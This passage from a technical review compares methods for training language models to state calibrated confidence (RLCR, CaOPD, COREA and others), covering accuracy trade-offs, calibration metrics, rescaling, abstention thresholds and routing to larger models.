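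Finlay and colleagues and Tan and colleagues found almost no trade-off on familiar tasks, so these results don't show that it is inevitable. The losses also don't follow the pattern expected from a flat reward. With RLCR, Olmo-3-7B lost more accuracy on tool use than on chemistry, even though it started with 54% on tool use and 34% on chemistry. According to Tan and colleagues, CAR's developers proposed a guaranteed difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers at low confidence, which should preserve more of the incentive to solve hard prompts. But CAR lost more accuracy than RLCR in all four settings. Unsuitable training settings for the two baselines could also have caused losses like these.

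Comparing CaOPD directly with RLCR exaggerates the calibration method's effect on accuracy. On chemistry with Qwen3-8B, CaOPD reached 80.3% accuracy and RLCR 65.8%, a difference of 14.5 points. But CaOPD was built on SDPO and RLCR on GRPO, and SDPO alone was 6.1 points more accurate than GRPO. Compared with the methods they were built on, CaOPD lost 0.3 points and RLCR lost 8.7.

CaOPD and RLCR differ in several ways, so this comparison does not show which difference protects accuracy. CaOPD teaches a group target by distillation, while RLCR teaches an instance target by reward. CaOPD also changes only the confidence text, so it resembles a method with separate credit. One could test these explanations by training a model on the same chemistry questions using GRPO with a group target and separate credit. If its accuracy matched that of plain GRPO, distillation would not be necessary to avoid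 the loss.

### A loss that appeared only on unfamiliar questions

Finlay and colleagues' experiments are reassuring except for the 30B result on GPQA. RLCR scored 42.8%, below both plain RLVR (59.9%) and the starting checkpoint (54.0%). This version of GPQA has only 198 questions, but the model answered each one 12 times, and a 17-point difference is far too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

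The other methods lost much less accuracy. CoCA-lite scored 61.4%, COREA-lite, which uses the group target, 58.8%, CALIBER 58.0% and DCPO-lite 55.7%. The three methods that state one number after the answer rank in the order the derivation predicts, since the group target does the least to weaken the incentive to solve hard prompts and the instance target does the most. But CALIBER's reward is about as flat as RLCR's on hard prompts, and CALIBER did not lose a similar amount of accuracy. At 7B, the methods differed by less than two points.

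Deliberate failure does not explain the result well either. If the additional wrong answers had all come with a confidence of 0, they would make up about 30% of RLCR's wrong answers, and confidence would separate them perfectly from the right ones. But RLCR's AUROC on GPQA was only 0.618, so the remaining wrong answers would generally need slightly higher confidence than the right ones, with an AUROC of about 0.45. More likely, this particular run harmed the model's general ability to answer such questions. Only further runs could show whether RLCR tends to do this at 30B.

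Finlay and colleagues could have selected a checkpoint with such a loss, because they chose the one with the best combination of ECE and AUROC on mathematics and did not consider accuracy. RLCR scored within a point of plain RLVR on those mathematics problems, and its scores there gave no sign of a problem on GPQA.

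## Checking the trained confidence

Calibration scores on familiar questions can hide problems, just as accuracy scores can. Developers should therefore check calibration error alongside a ranking score, and repeat the test on unfamiliar tasks and after further training. They should also compare the trained confidence with simpler alternatives, then test it in the decision that will depend on it.

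### Calibration error beside a ranking score

Finlay and colleagues' 30B CoCA-lite model had a very low ECE on mathematics but in effect stated a constant. Its results on the other tests show which constant. A model that always states $c$ has an ECE equal to the distance between $c$ and its accuracy, and $c=0.805$ fits all four test sets:

| Test set | Accuracy | Measured ECE | ECE if the model always stated 0.805 | Measured AUROC |
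|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| GPQA | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.495 |
| SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.487 |

The same constant also reproduces the four Brier scores to within 0.001. The model had learned to state about 0.8 on almost any question, which happened to suit the mathematics problems.

ECE is also misleading on small test sets, because every chance difference between accuracy and confidence within a bin adds to the score. A perfectly calibrated model that spread its answers evenly over ten bins would have an expected ECE of about 0.12 on 68 questions and 0.07 on 210, which appear to be the sizes of CaOPD's two tests. A model that stated its true accuracy, say 0.7, after every answer would have an expected ECE of about 0.04 on 68 questions, because all its answers fall into one bin. ECE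 on small tests therefore favours models that state a constant, a bias the Brier score does not have.

Scores also depend on how unreadable responses are handled. Finlay and colleagues discard malformed responses before calculating their scores. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, count a response without a readable answer and confidence as wrong and fully confident. Discarding unreadable responses can improve a model's scores when it fails to write a number on hard questions, so developers should also report the share of unreadable responses.

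### What strict pairwise ranking adds

Zhang and colleagues call their strict ranking score strict pairwise ranking (SPR). If $q_+$ and $q_-$ are the confidences of a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{SPR}=\Pr(q_+>q_-),\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}=\mathrm{SPR}+\tfrac12\Pr(q_+=q_-).$$

They argue that an AUROC of 0.5 can hide the fact that a model states 1.0 after every answer. SPR makes this obvious because it falls to zero. But it can also mislead, as four invented models show:

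| Stated confidence | SPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 after every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| A random number between 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 after 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, otherwise 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Higher after every wrong answer than after any right one | 0 | 0 |

The third model separates right answers from wrong ones well, but its score is lower because it uses only two confidence values. SPR also gives the same score to a model that is equally confident in every answer and one that is always more confident in the wrong answer than the right one. Developers can avoid these problems by reporting how often the right answer in a pair gets higher, equal or lower confidence than the wrong one, since both scores can be calculated from those three shares.

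Because both scores usually pool answers to different prompts, they do not show whether a model recognises its own mistakes. To check that, developers can sample several rollouts per prompt and compare only answers to the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_x\sum_{i\in\text{right}(x)}\sum_{j\in\text{wrong}(x)}\bigl(\mathbb{1}[q_i>q_j]+\tfrac12\mathbb{1}[q_i=q_j]\bigr)}{\sum_x n_{\text{right}}(x)\,n_{\text{wrong}}(x)}.$$

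A model that states its exact success rate on every prompt scores 0.5 on this measure, however high its ordinary AUROC. Prompts with only right or only wrong rollouts contribute no pairs, so the test needs more prompts than a pooled one. With eight rollouts, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time has a 57% chance of mixed results. Finlay and colleagues sampled 12 responses to each GPQA question and three to each question in the other sets, which would be enough to calculate this score.

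### CaOPD on unfamiliar tasks and after further training

Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry or tool use with SDFT, with and without CaOPD, and tested them on the other task. They also trained models on both tasks in turn and tested them on the second. Each cell gives the value for plain SDFT and then for SDFT with CaOPD:

| Model | Training | Test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | SPR |
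|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | tool use | chemistry | 36.7% → 44.3% | 0.961 → 0.334 | 0.599 → 0.358 | 0.591 → 0.365 | 0.353 → 0.348 |
| Olmo-3-7B | tool use | chemistry | 32.9% → 38.1% | 0.903 → 0.752 | 0.574 → 0.371 | 0.558 → 0.378 | 0.287 → 0.411 |
| Qwen3-8B | chemistry | tool use | 66.2% → 64.7% | 0.991 → 0.954 | 0.329 → 0.307 | 0.331 → 0.315 | 0.166 → 0.332 |
| Olmo-3-7B | chemistry | tool use | 50.0% → 54.4% | 0.872 → 0.864 | 0.381 → 0.320 | 0.391 → 0.359 | 0.360 → 0.428 |
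| Qwen3-8B | tool use, then chemistry | chemistry | 46.2% → 48.6% | 0.968 → 0.438 | 0.513 → 0.126 | 0.508 → 0.209 | 0.230 → 0.662 |
| Olmo-3-7B | tool use, then chemistry | chemistry | 42.9% → 42.4% | 0.926 → 0.458 | 0.500 → 0.147 | 0.491 → 0.248 | 0.262 → 0.459 |
| Qwen3-8B | chemistry, then tool use | tool use | 64.7% → 66.2% | 0.999 → 0.768 | 0.352 → 0.253 | 0.353 → 0.264 | 0.000 → 0.510 |
| Olmo-3-7B | chemistry, then tool use | tool use | 69.1% → 67.6% | 0.985 → 0.427 | 0.294 → 0.285 | 0.294 → 0.331 | 0.349 → 0.548 |

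CaOPD lowered ECE in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a "generalizable meta-skill" of turning its internal uncertainty into a number. In their main example, the first row, ECE fell by 40% but SPR did not improve. Mean confidence dropped to about 11 points below accuracy, but ECE was still 0.358, so the model was very overconfident on some answers and very underconfident on others, and these errors partly cancelled out in the mean.

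On the task they had not been trained on, all four CaOPD models also had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score a model gets on any test by always stating 0.5.

Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry with CaOPD hardly changed its stated confidence on tool use, which averaged 0.971 before training and 0.954 after. Its accuracy on tool use was 64.7% both times. On chemistry, the trained model's stated confidence averaged 0.382, so most of the doubt it had learned to express did not carry over to tool use.

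After training on both tasks, Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on chemistry than when it had trained on chemistry alone, with an ECE of 0.126 instead of 0.266. The second task gave the model more practice at stating confidence, which may explain the improvement. Olmo-3-7B, also trained on both tasks, became underconfident on tool use, with an average stated confidence of 42.7% and an accuracy of 67.6%. Its Brier score was worse than plain SDFT's. After training on tool use alone, it had been overconfident by 17 points.

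Zhang and colleagues say that CaOPD prevents "calibration forgetting", the loss of calibration during further training. However, after training a model on two tasks in sequence, they report results only for the second, and forgetting would show up on the first. They also say that plain SDFT's accuracy on tool use recovered to its in-domain level of 64.7%, but the in-domain level was 67.6%, and 64.7% was the untrained model's score.

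### RLCR on unfamiliar questions

RLCR's ranking ability transferred better in Finlay and colleagues' experiments, although the training data and tests are too different for a direct comparison with CaOPD. The table compares the starting checkpoint with the model after RLCR training on mathematics and adds the Brier score that the RLCR model would get by always stating its average accuracy on that test:

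| Model and test set | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 0.584 → 0.601 | 0.415 → 0.265 | 0.237 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.763 → 0.814 | 0.269 → 0.198 | 0.231 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.592 → 0.655 | 0.585 → 0.399 | 0.047 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.626 → 0.618 | 0.259 → 0.260 | 0.245 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.597 → 0.808 | 0.300 → 0.197 | 0.246 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.583 → 0.670 | 0.849 → 0.268 | 0.047 |

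AUROC rose in five of the six comparisons, and on TriviaQA both models also beat the constant. On SimpleQA, they ranked their answers somewhat better than before but remained far too confident. Rescaling the numbers with some labelled SimpleQA questions could correct the overconfidence. On GPQA, where AUROC barely changed, rescaling would help less because the numbers contain little information about which answers are right.

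### Sampling and probes

Zhang and colleagues present CaOPD as a way to confine repeated sampling to training instead of doing it for every user question. A rough calculation supports the argument that this saves compute. Suppose training takes 100 steps with 32 prompts each and needs eight extra rollouts per prompt, or 25,600 in total. Sampling eight answers per user question instead of one adds seven responses each time, so after about 3,700 questions it would generate more extra responses than training did.

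The argument about quality, that CaOPD achieves "self-consistency-level calibration", is weaker because self-consistency was not run on the test questions. A proper comparison would test both methods on the same questions, along with a mixture of agreement and stated confidence from two samples, which worked well for reasoning models in experiments by Del, Kängsepp and colleagues.

Another alternative leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built one for comparison with COREA. Their probe averages the activations in the last layer over the response and passes them through a two-layer network. They trained it on answers from an ordinary RLVR model to 16,000 mathematics problems. The results are averages over six test sets:

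| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR model, stated confidence | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| RLVR model, average token probability | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| RLVR model, probe | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Model trained with the RLCR reward, stated confidence | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Model trained with the COREA reward, stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.72 |

The probe ranked answers as well as either kind of trained confidence. COREA had a lower ECE, but rescaling could narrow that difference. Stated confidence is still more convenient for users who have only the model's text, because a probe needs the model's activations.

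### Rescaling the number

Rescaling takes the model's confidence and changes it with a function fitted on labelled questions. The model's answers stay the same. Four common methods, written for a single confidence $q$ with $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, are:

- Temperature scaling: $\sigma\bigl(\tfrac{1}{T}\log\tfrac{q}{1-q}\bigr)$, with one fitted constant $T$.
- Platt scaling: $\sigma\bigl(a\log\tfrac{q}{1-q}+b\bigr)$, which adds a shift.
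- Beta calibration: $\sigma\bigl(a\log q-b\log(1-q)+c\bigr)$, which can treat the two ends of the scale differently.
- Isotonic regression: the best-fitting function that never decreases.

Temperature scaling can't correct a model that states 0.9 confidence but is right only 40% of the time, because a temperature above 1 moves stated confidence towards 0.5 but never past it. The shift in Platt scaling can correct this. Values of exactly 0 or 1 need clipping before scaling, because their log-odds are infinite.

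These methods all give the same rescaled confidence to answers that started with the same confidence, and AUROC does not change as long as the fitted function rises with $q$. Rescaling can therefore remove overconfidence but cannot add information about which answers are correct. A trained model should be compared with a rescaled version of the untrained one to check whether training did more than rescaling could.

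CaOPD does not always pass this test. After plain SDFT, Qwen3-8B states a confidence of 1.0 almost every time on tool use, but its accuracy is 67.6%. Stating 0.676 every time instead would give a Brier score of about 0.219, better than the 0.242 of the model trained with CaOPD.

### Which improvements survive rescaling

Nikas and colleagues tested rescaling together with three ways of changing a model. They suspected that models hold useful information about whether a question is ambiguous. To find it, they gave a model 907 pairs of sentences, each with an ambiguous and a clear version, and averaged the differences between its activations on the two versions to get a direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity.

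Steering adds such a direction to the activations while the model answers. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights on ordinary questions and answers. DART, their proposed method, also uses LoRA but penalises changes in the activations that lie outside the ambiguity directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=(1-\lambda_i)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE},i}+\lambda_i\,\lVert(I-P)(h_i-h_{0,i})\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE},i}$ is the ordinary loss on the right answer, $h_{0,i}$ and $h_i$ are the activations before and after training, and $P$ projects onto the ambiguity directions. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the model's current probability for the right answer, so the penalty matters most on questions the model already answers well.

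For Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that often have several readings, the results before rescaling were:

| Method | Smooth ECE | Decision score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART, random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART, ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

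Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a smoothed curve. The decision score, AUC-EURO, measures how useful the confidence is for decisions compared with perfect knowledge of which answers are right. F1 measures overlap with the reference answers. Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the calibration improvement. The ambiguity directions lowered calibration error further but left the decision score almost unchanged.

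All four rescaling methods substantially reduced calibration error. Combining them with LoRA or DART often improved the results further, but steering still improved the decision score after rescaling in only one of seven models. In the other six, rescaling could provide most of what steering added, with fewer resources.

These results use token probabilities. All three methods generally improved stated confidence less. The study does not include a method that trains on success rates from rollouts. Making the same comparison for CaOPD or RLCR would require a rescaled baseline on the same questions.

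Rescaling also depends on labelled questions that resemble those the model will be asked. A function fitted to Olmo-3-7B after training on tool use alone would lower its confidence. The same function would make the model even more underconfident after training on chemistry and then tool use, since that training already leaves it underconfident.

When no labels exist, the model from before post-training can sometimes be used to calibrate the post-trained model. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that pre-trained models are often fairly well calibrated, so they adjust the post-trained model's temperature until its token confidence matches the pre-trained model's. They use only questions where both models choose the same answer, because otherwise the two confidences refer to different answers. The method needs token probabilities from both models, and its single temperature mainly corrects the overall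 level of confidence.

### Declining to answer

A confidence number is useful if it leads to better decisions. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs $c$ and declining is worth 0. Answering has an expected value of $p-c(1-p)$, so the model should answer only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining scores 0, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.75. The 30B CoCA-lite model, whose stated confidence is about 0.8 almost everywhere, would answer nearly every question. It would gain an average of 0.31 points per question on mathematics but lose an average of 2.80 on SimpleQA.

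For a fair test, developers should set the threshold on one group of labelled questions and apply it to another. They should report the share of questions the model answers as well as its accuracy on them, because a model can reach high accuracy by answering only a few easy ones. At a threshold of 0.75, an underconfident model like Olmo-3-7B after training on both tasks would probably decline many tool-use requests that it could handle.

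### Passing questions to a larger model

COREA sends a question to a larger model when the small model's stated confidence is below a threshold. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the small model and Qwen2.5-32B as the large one, both trained with the COREA reward. For each test, they set the threshold to the large model's average accuracy. They estimated costs from token counts, assuming that output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens and that price is proportional to model size.

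They report savings of 6.7% on familiar mathematics, 21.5% on other mathematics and 16.8% on other subjects, with accuracy less than two points below the large model's. The individual tests vary much more. The last column gives the accuracy one would expect from sending each question to one of the two models at random, with the share set so that the average cost equals COREA's:

| Test set | Large model alone | COREA | Change in cost | Questions passed on | Random choice at the same cost |
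|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath500 | 69.0% | 67.5% | −6.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| MATH-500 | 81.2% | 80.0% | −16.4% | 43.1% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 94.2% | −55.7% | 17.1% | 91.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 47.0% | 44.3% | −0.4% | 65.6% | 46.9% |
| GPQA | 43.4% | 38.2% | −21.7% | 45.8% | 40.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.7% | 81.3% | −12.3% | 63.8% | 80.8% |

COREA beat the random choice on three tests and lost to it on the other three. The confidence number was still informative on DeepMath500, where sending 59.9% of questions to the large model at random would have given an accuracy of 64.0%, compared with COREA's 67.5%. But COREA runs the small model on every question, at about a quarter of the cost of an answer from the large model. A random choice runs only one model per question, and the savings can cover sending more questions to the large one.

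COREA did best on GSM8K, where the small model could answer most questions itself. On OlympiadBench, it passed on nearly two thirds of the questions, so the extra attempts used up almost all the savings. On GPQA, the small model's AUROC was only 0.54, so its confidence gave little indication of which questions to pass on.

The other systems in the study had similar trouble. With the RLCR reward, the small model passed 72.5% of DeepMath500 questions to the large model. That system cost 2.5% more than the large model alone and was 2.7 points less accurate. Systems based on the probe or on a separate routing model saved more than COREA but lost more accuracy, and they scored within a point of random routing at the same cost.

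The threshold may also send too many questions to the large model. Questions that are hard for the small model are often hard for the large one, so the large model's average accuracy overstates how much it can help with them. On DeepMath500, lowering the threshold from 0.69 to 0.4 cut costs by a further 14% and accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Routing saves more money when the small model is much cheaper. In a second experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in front of the same large one, COREA cut costs by 38.9% on unfamiliar mathematics and 42.4% on other subjects. Its accuracy was 70.7% on the mathematics and 67.6% on the other subjects, compared with 61.9% and 56.1% for choosing between the models at random at the same cost. But it was 8.9 and 3.8 points less accurate than the large model alone, and 13.2 points less accurate on DeepMath500. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had to use an early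 checkpoint because, with more training, the small model began to state a confidence of 0 on most questions.

Zhang and colleagues propose the same use for small models trained with CaOPD but have not tested it. A test would need to measure the accuracy and cost of both models at several thresholds and compare the results with choosing between the models at random for the same cost. The test could also have the small model state its confidence before answering, which would let it hand off a hard question without attempting it.
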